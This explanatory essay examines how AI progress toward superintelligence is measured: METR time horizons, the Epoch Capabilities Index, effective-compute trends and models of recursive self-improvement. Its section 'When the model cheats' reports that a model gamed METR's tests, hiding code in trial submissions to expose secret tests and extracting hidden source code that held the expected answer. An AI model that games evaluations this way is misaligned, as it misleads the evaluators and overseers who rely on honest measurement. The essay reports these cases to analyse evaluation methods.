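Hours of human work are an attractive unit for a gap that extends past human ability because task length, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model has a stated probability of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models, gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Time horizons are a good way to follow progress on well-defined software work but a poor measure of the distance to superintelligence, and in 2026 the strongest models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

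### From stopwatch to curve

METR begins by hiring and timing skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If several succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that takes one expert two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. If nobody has attempted a task, or nobody has finished it, a researcher usually estimates the time.

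The tasks vary enormously in length, as *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows. A question about the syntax of a programming language takes a few seconds. Writing code for graphics chips to speed up a tool for testing stock trades takes about eight hours. One of the hardest tasks, which takes about 30 hours, is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

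A model then attempts every task several times through a harness, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, with a wide band of mixed results in between. METR summarises this pattern with a logistic curve, which falls from 1 to 0 in an S shape as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the length of the task. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

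METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close variations of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of $n$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of 16 tasks then counts as four, which stops one large family from dominating the result.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

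### Twelve hours, or twenty seconds

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Those two figures determine the whole curve. At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter, so 70 minutes must equal 720 minutes multiplied by $(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Solving for the slope gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(720/70)} \approx 0.595$$

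The curve is easier to read as odds of success, which equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$. With this slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds by about a third. The odds are four to one at 70 minutes and even at 12 hours. At 40 hours, a full working week, they are about one to two, so the model should succeed about a third of the time.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Taken literally, this means that a model with an even chance of finishing a task that takes an expert a day and a half would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take an expert about 20 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. For example, if the marking program rejects correct answers on one task in fifty, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

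The 20-second figure comes from extrapolating a curve far beyond the data that determine its shape. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose to over two hours. With horizons of 9 and 2 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes, more than ten times the original figure.

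The other end of the curve has a similar problem. None of METR's tasks at that time took longer than 30 hours, so the one-in-three chance on a 40-hour task is also an extrapolation, though a much milder one. For a 2,000-hour task, about a working year, the curve gives a success rate of nearly 5%, but no evidence supports that figure.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time evidently explains only part of what makes a task hard for a model. For users, running the model again helps only with the tasks on which its results are mixed.

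### How METR ran out of hard tasks

Every test of this kind eventually saturates, meaning models solve most of its hardest items and its scores no longer distinguish the strong models. On an ordinary exam, the scores bunch near the top. Lee's example is MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

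A time horizon has no maximum, but the estimate becomes more uncertain as a model saturates the test tasks. To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails. Without enough of them, horizons of 15 and 60 hours fit the results about equally well.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But human experts had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

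The new suite also changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster, but most of that change came from the choice of tasks.

The extra tasks did narrow the uncertainty for a while, but the next models widened it again:

| Model | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty | Top of range ÷ bottom |
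|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 or 270 hours | 5 to 11,400 hours | 2,280 |

The figures for the first three models date from January. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

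The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left very few tasks for finding the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to around eight or twenty hours.

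The March note shows how much the estimate also depended on the statistics. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good. The drop could also suggest that the model had seen the answers, though Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them.

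Errors in the human times also affect the results. METR found that one expert's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short. Because of this noise, the longest times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that reach them. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes using only the private tasks. METR considers these corrections very uncertain and thinks the choice of tasks causes more error than any modelling choice. In May it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

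Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are much more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one expert and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out the attempts that human experts failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that affects all models equally cancels out of the growth rate but still distorts estimates of how far a model has to go.

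Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that having one person complete one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Having three people separately complete each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000, and METR would have to find a skilled programmer who could spare a month 90 times.

### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse in a new way, by cheating. METR (2026) tested the model before release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

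凤凰网's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of either 11.3 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these runs. The lower figure, about a day and a half of work, must come from the stricter treatment of cheating. The higher figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the top of the uncertainty range, 11,400 hours, is almost six years of full-time work.

Neither way of counting runs in which a model steals the answer is clearly right. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have worked out the answer itself. Counting them as successes is worse, because a stolen answer shows only that the model could break into the test. The time horizon therefore partly measures how a model behaves when a shortcut is available, which METR thinks can also depend on the wording of the prompt. The strict count is probably the better guide for an employer,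 who still needs working software after a model cheats to pass the tests, but breaking into the test is itself a relevant skill for someone worried about dangerous abilities.

### The November update

METR responded to saturation on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which published new results for public models, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update includes much longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

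Horizons continued to grow on tasks that a program can check. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures are consistent, since Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and seven months of growth at that rate would give about 46 hours by September, when Astra came out. The one-week figure is still less certain than the minutes and hours reported for older models, because the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates.

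Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored these and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with models producing no useful designs, unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the useless designs came from other models. Either way, models rated "borderline" are still far from producing a design that METR would want to run.

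These results also show why measurement is getting harder, even with more money for long tasks. A program can mark a thousand coding attempts overnight, but an experienced person has to read a proposed evaluation and judge its quality, and two such people may disagree. The verdict is a phrase like "borderline", which can't be plotted on a chart of hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

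Developers can train models directly on checkable tasks, so a suite of such tasks may also overstate general progress, and may do so more with each new model. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the models' low scores, which fit his and Narayanan's view that a benchmark of self-contained tasks is a weak guide to what AI will do in an organisation.

### Clean tasks and real jobs

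METR itself describes the tasks in its suite as much "cleaner" than real work, because each comes with a full description and a clear test of success. Real projects often begin with someone who isn't sure what they want, and the goal changes as people see the first results. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to maintain, and the agents' performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole by people rather than by automatic tests.

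METR's human times also come from hired experts who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one a new freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time. A model with a 40-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee gets done in a week.

No task in the suite involves other people, so an agent never has to get a decision from a busy manager or notice that two colleagues want incompatible things. The suite also omits most other fields. METR has found similar exponential growth elsewhere, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. With a difference of three orders of magnitude, an agent with a horizon of a working week in one field would have a horizon of less than two and a half minutes in another.

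In OpenAI's own research, agents' success depends heavily on the kind of task. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) looked at how agents perform on work that OpenAI's employees give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The 46% figure implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real research tasks, less than a tenth of the working week that GPT-6 Astra reaches on METR's suite.

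The difference looks far larger at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for METR's kind of task. For the same models, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, Naam puts the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. That implies 80% horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

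These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The 26.7 hours is a projection from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not a METR measurement. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, no model can succeed at more than 80% of them, and even the most capable model would have an 80% horizon of practically zero. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis.

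Still, real jobs include impossible and vague requests, and a good employee notices them and asks. Naam is right that a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean someone can hand over three days of work and come back when it's finished. The size of the ratio is much less certain than its direction.

### What would an infinite horizon mean?

Suppose METR had unlimited money and an unlimited supply of long tasks. A model whose success rate never fell below 50%, however long the task, would have an infinite 50% horizon. Such a model could still be unreliable. For example, if it solved 60% of tasks at every length, it would have no 80% horizon.

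This might happen sooner than it sounds. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, had already found her January forecast for 2026 too low. She argues that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project divides fairly well, and people nearly always break a year-long one into pieces. For the same reason, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task.

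If every large project can be divided in this way, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep careful records. Cotra suspects this won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. The large software rewrites of 2026 avoided much of that difficulty because the old program already showed how to divide the work.

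A model with an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would be very useful, but it would not be a superintelligence. A task's length is normally the time human experts needed to finish it, so passing every task would show that the model can do what skilled contractors can do given enough time. The model would be faster than the contractors, since METR finds that agents typically take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete. It could still be very bad at negotiating or designing biology experiments. Even within software, it might be able to write any program someone specified but be unable to judge which programs were worth writing.

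Hours of human work also can't measure tasks that people can't do, which is where superhuman ability begins. The Riemann hypothesis had no proof until November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude produced the one that the Lean community certified, so there is no human time to assign to it. One could count the years that mathematicians had spent on the problem, but those were failed attempts, and the scale is based on successful work.

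One could still try to express DeepMind's bar for ASI in hours. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in about 400 million hours. That is ten million working weeks, or about 23 doublings from where GPT-6 Astra is now. But one of Cotra's colleagues has suggested that the calendar time a large team needs is a better guide to a task's difficulty than the hours one person would need. By that measure, the same bar is ten years, or about 520 weeks. If a team couldn't finish today's week-long tasks any faster than one person can, the gap is only nine doublings, even though the models and the bar are the same.

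Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the wider point that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Fithian could find the flat stretch because METR has plenty of tasks of that length, but nobody has the data to say whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a working week and 400 million hours.

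## What does a single capability index say about the gap?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is good for ranking models and tracking how fast they improve, but it can't measure how far they are from superintelligence. It combines results from 41 benchmarks of varying difficulty into one score per model, so that it can keep tracking progress after METR's measurements saturate. Two AI models, one from 2024 and one from 2025, set the scale, and no score on it represents a person, let alone a superintelligence.

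### How the index joins its tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model $m$ gets one number for its ability, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability, is steep when the questions are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve to task lengths, but this method doesn't require timing humans because it estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

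Three scores Epoch AI publishes for two small OpenAI models show how this works. OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition problems for strong school students, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (medium reasoning) | 78% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano (high reasoning) | to be predicted | 8% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both slopes are 1. The formula then makes ability minus difficulty equal to the natural logarithm of the score divided by the shortfall from 100%. For GPT-5 mini, this is 1.27 on OTIS and −1.45 on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is 2.72 units harder. GPT-5 nano is at −2.44 on FrontierMath, about one unit below GPT-5 mini. Its ability should therefore be about 0.3 units above the difficulty of OTIS, giving it a score of roughly 57% there.

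The real calculation estimates the slopes as well as the abilities and difficulties, all at once. Ho and colleagues used a program to find the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the 1,324 actual scores they had, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks, which is how the scale covers several years of progress.

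However, the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty in the example changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so somebody has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

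Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't make it 16% more capable, because the percentage depends on the values Epoch chose for its two fixed points. If Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 1, Fable 5.2 would score 2.2, more than double GPT-5's score. On either scale, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Scores and pace in 2026

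Mantell and Stewart reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was a record when Anthropic released the model and five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score later in November. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would lead to about 168 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is about half a year ahead of the trend. Mantell and Stewart caution that this is a single data point.

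The index is best suited to detecting changes in the pace of progress, because whether the slope has doubled doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in April 2024, when the best models went from gaining 0.35 units a year to gaining 0.69. However, on simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

The slope for the best model also doesn't show which company is improving. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, after which it caught up and took the lead. Many people credit that later acceleration to coding agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI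 did. If so, each company sped up once, and the speedup shouldn't be expected to keep compounding. The data are too sparse to settle this, and even with more data, an index of results couldn't identify the cause.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

In September, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By November, Astra's score was 169, probably for two reasons. Epoch refits all the scores together as results arrive, so a model's score can change even when nobody has tested that model again. Epoch had also just switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The switch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

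Scores are only comparable if they come from the same fit. Subtracting Astra's September score of 166 from Fable 5.2's November score of 174 gives Fable a lead of eight points, but the two November scores give a lead of five. The three-point difference is about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic also runs a version of the index internally, with hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly its own. Scores from that version can't be compared directly with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a third party's page of notes on that organisation.

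Using the Bayesian method, Mantell and Stewart also estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. That index combines a different set of tests. Epoch's 99% accounts for noise in the scores but not for Epoch's choice of benchmarks, which evidently matters more.

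### Mathematics 170, software 164

Epoch also calculates the index for separate domains. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as you would expect from a model with a general score of 170. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company choosing a programming model by the general score would have picked the wrong one. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index also ranked Fable 5.1 above Astra, 70 to 67.

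Which model ranks highest overall therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind people have written. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without changing the questions. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

They nevertheless defend the single number because it predicts most benchmark scores well. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The exceptions follow a pattern that Epoch's Greg Burnham calls "Claudiness", which is strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two numbers, general ability and Claudiness, explain most of the variation in benchmark scores.

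That is a reasonable defence for comparing language models, but it doesn't help much with superintelligence. A statistical summary of the differences between models will leave out any weakness they all share. None of the models that Hong tested on Epoch's own work met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. If they all lack judgement, they could still lack it after the index rises another 50 points.

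### Why no score marks superintelligence

Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. But an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, higher than about 98% of the population, while an ECI of 130 means that a model is as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't show how it compares with people.

The benchmarks are a more serious obstacle. People wrote the questions and know the answers, or how to check them. The group of experts that sets DeepMind's bar for ASI would get nearly everything right on any of these tests. The formula can't give the group a definite position, because its curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score implies infinite ability. A model that also got everything right would have no definite position either, and the index couldn't show whether the model or the group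 was better.

Scores of 100% already cause a practical problem. To use one, a program may have to treat it as slightly less. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, counting it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and counting it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) reports this effect in the title of a LessWrong post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Results on harder benchmarks constrain the estimate, but only while such benchmarks exist. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, besides its near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest part of FrontierMath.

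Most models score close to zero on new, very hard benchmarks. The curve is nearly flat near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, which matters most for measuring the distance to superintelligence.

Even lower on the scale, a point may not be worth the same everywhere. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about equally well. Under the straight line, going from 85% to 95% on a test takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%, but under the S-shaped curve it takes three times as much. Since both fit about equally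 well, the data can't settle how far apart two strong models are.

Comparing the index with time horizons raises the same difficulty. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours implies about 33 hours for a model at 166 and 50 hours for one at 169. METR's result for Astra, about a working week, lies between the two, so the conversion has held up well, at least for METR's kind of task. But because a fixed gain in points corresponds to a doubling in hours, the same year of progress can be steady in points and exponential in hours, and we can't tell from either scale which description is right.

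### What could anchor the top?

Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model, so a person could get a score on the index by taking four tests. That score would depend on how many tests of each kind the person took, because people have a different pattern of strengths from models. For example, a hypothetical adult might get 85% on common-sense puzzles with a difficulty of 150, but only 5% on competition mathematics with a difficulty of 138. If both slopes are 0.3 per point, the puzzles put this person at about 156 and the mathematics at about 128, a difference equal to two years of AI progress.

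Human baselines would work better within a domain. A median programmer and an excellent one could each have a position on the software scale, and knowing when models passed them would be informative. But these would be landmarks for AGI and expert-level ability rather than superintelligence. A well-staffed organisation with plenty of time would be off the top of the scale, for the reason already given.

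Unsolved problems avoid this, since nobody knows the answers in advance. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of them. A model that solves one has done something no person had, and a program such as Lean can check the proof. This is good evidence of narrow superhuman ability, but a problem can be unsolved because it is very hard or because few people have tried it. Its difficulty is also hard to estimate while every model scores zero. In 2026, models solved much of the list of famous problems while still failing at office work, so solving all of them would not establish superintelligence.

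Contests can measure ability beyond the human level. Two chess programs can play each other even when no person can beat either, and the Elo rating system turns the results into a scale without a maximum. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one. People can be rated on the same scale, so it also measures how far a program is above the best person. Models could compete against teams of experts in the same way at writing software or designing experiments, and a model's margin over those teams would be the closest available measure of its distance from the ASI bar. Epoch leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

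A test whose scores aren't capped at human level can still have an upper limit. A contest to find a lower exponent for matrix multiplication would have ended in November, when OpenAI released the proof that no method can get below 9/4. The Legg-Hutter score has an upper limit in AIXI, but nobody can compute it. Each contest also covers only one activity, while superintelligence requires a lead in virtually all of them. Someone could hold a hundred contests and check whether the model beats the expert teams in each. An average would not be enough, because a model that won 99 and lost badly at noticing its own mistakes would have an excellent average without being superintelligent.

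## How does a gap in capability become a forecast in years?

Converting a capability gap into a forecast in years requires an estimate of the rate of progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a model 42 points below some target would be three years away from it, or a year and a half if the pace doubled. A much smaller gap can stay open indefinitely if nobody knows how to close it. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 had two years earlier. The size of a gap and the time needed to close it therefore require separate evidence. As of late 2026, much of the disagreement about dates concerns how much AI will speed up its own development.

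### Elevenfold a year

Many forecasts start from effective compute, which combines how much computing power developers have with how efficiently they use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three trends. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it each year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which is worth as much as tripling the hardware. Together these give

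$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 because all three factors are uncertain. Researchers estimate the algorithm factor by working out how much less computing it now takes to match an old result, such as the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Using modern benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated this factor at about 6 instead of 3, which would raise the product to 22.5.

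Tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 1,000 in three years. It is fairly safe to predict that work models can already do will get cheaper. Even without growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. At that price, today's models would be far more useful, though no more capable.

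The gain in ability from a thousandfold increase in effective compute is much less certain, and Genewein and colleagues leave it open. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces linear progress. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Chess programs followed the linear pattern and still surpassed every human player. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that their ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms rose exponentially.

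Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that one GPT generation, the step from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next, has recently taken about 1,000 times as much effective compute. That increase takes three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 2.2 years if it grows 22.5-fold. At those rates, superintelligence would arrive in roughly four to six years if it were two generations away, and in 11 to 15 if it were five. Nobody knows how many generations away it is, because superintelligence has no known position on any of the scales.

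### The self-improvement loop

This arithmetic assumes constant growth rates. They might rise if AI does more of the research, because better AI could find better algorithms, which would make the AI better still. I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and researchers now call it recursive self-improvement. Whether it speeds up or slows to a stop depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

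The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model that several recent papers build on. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. The speed at which $A$ improves is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ is positive and reflects ideas getting harder to find. Once AI does the research, labour equals the computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency $A$, so

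$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With fixed computing power, progress speeds up only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. In an invented example where $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, all the later ones, however many, would fit into the next 26 months. If $\beta$ were 1 instead, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, so progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

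Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown to try to determine which case is real. When both grow steadily, the first rate divided by the second equals $\lambda/\beta$ in the model, so the loop accelerates if software has improved faster than research effort has grown.

The computing needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every 8 months (plausibly 5 to 14). The cost of running one has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimates about six months for both, and judges that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, using the number of researchers as an approximation of effort. If so, AI that could do all of the research might produce dramatically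 better AI within months, without any new chips.

Forethought considers two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model could take months. Forethought replies that more efficient software also speeds up experiments and training. That seems right, but the historical comparison may still give researchers too much credit for progress in software. While the number of researchers was growing, the computing power behind the largest training runs also grew about fourfold a year. If part of the progress in software came from having more chips to experiment on, a loop running on fixed hardware would be weaker than the comparison suggests.

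Ord points out that each turn of the loop also takes time, which he calls the generation time. If every turn takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. If the first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number fit into a year. Growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite by a definite date, therefore requires the generation time to approach zero.

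This result shouldn't reassure anyone much. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and superintelligence doesn't require it. If each turn took a month and doubled capability, capability would still increase 4,096-fold in a year. The result is more useful for predicting when very fast growth would end, probably when developers could no longer shorten the turns.

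Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued in September that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a simplified model, which is not Naam's own, a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size. A loop with a fifth of that strength would produce a second improvement 20% as large as the first, then one 4% as large, and so on. The follow-on gains would total only 25% of the original improvement, or 11% if the loop had a tenth of the strength. In such a loop, AI could contribute to its own development for years without setting off an explosion.

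Naam first argues that benchmarks differ from real research. He estimated that in real research, models at OpenAI and Google are 80% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. He also sees sharply diminishing returns. Companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, so they may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. Forethought also allows for diminishing returns but judges the loop strong enough to overcome them. Much of the dispute is probably about how much past progress came from researchers and how much from the growing resources they used.

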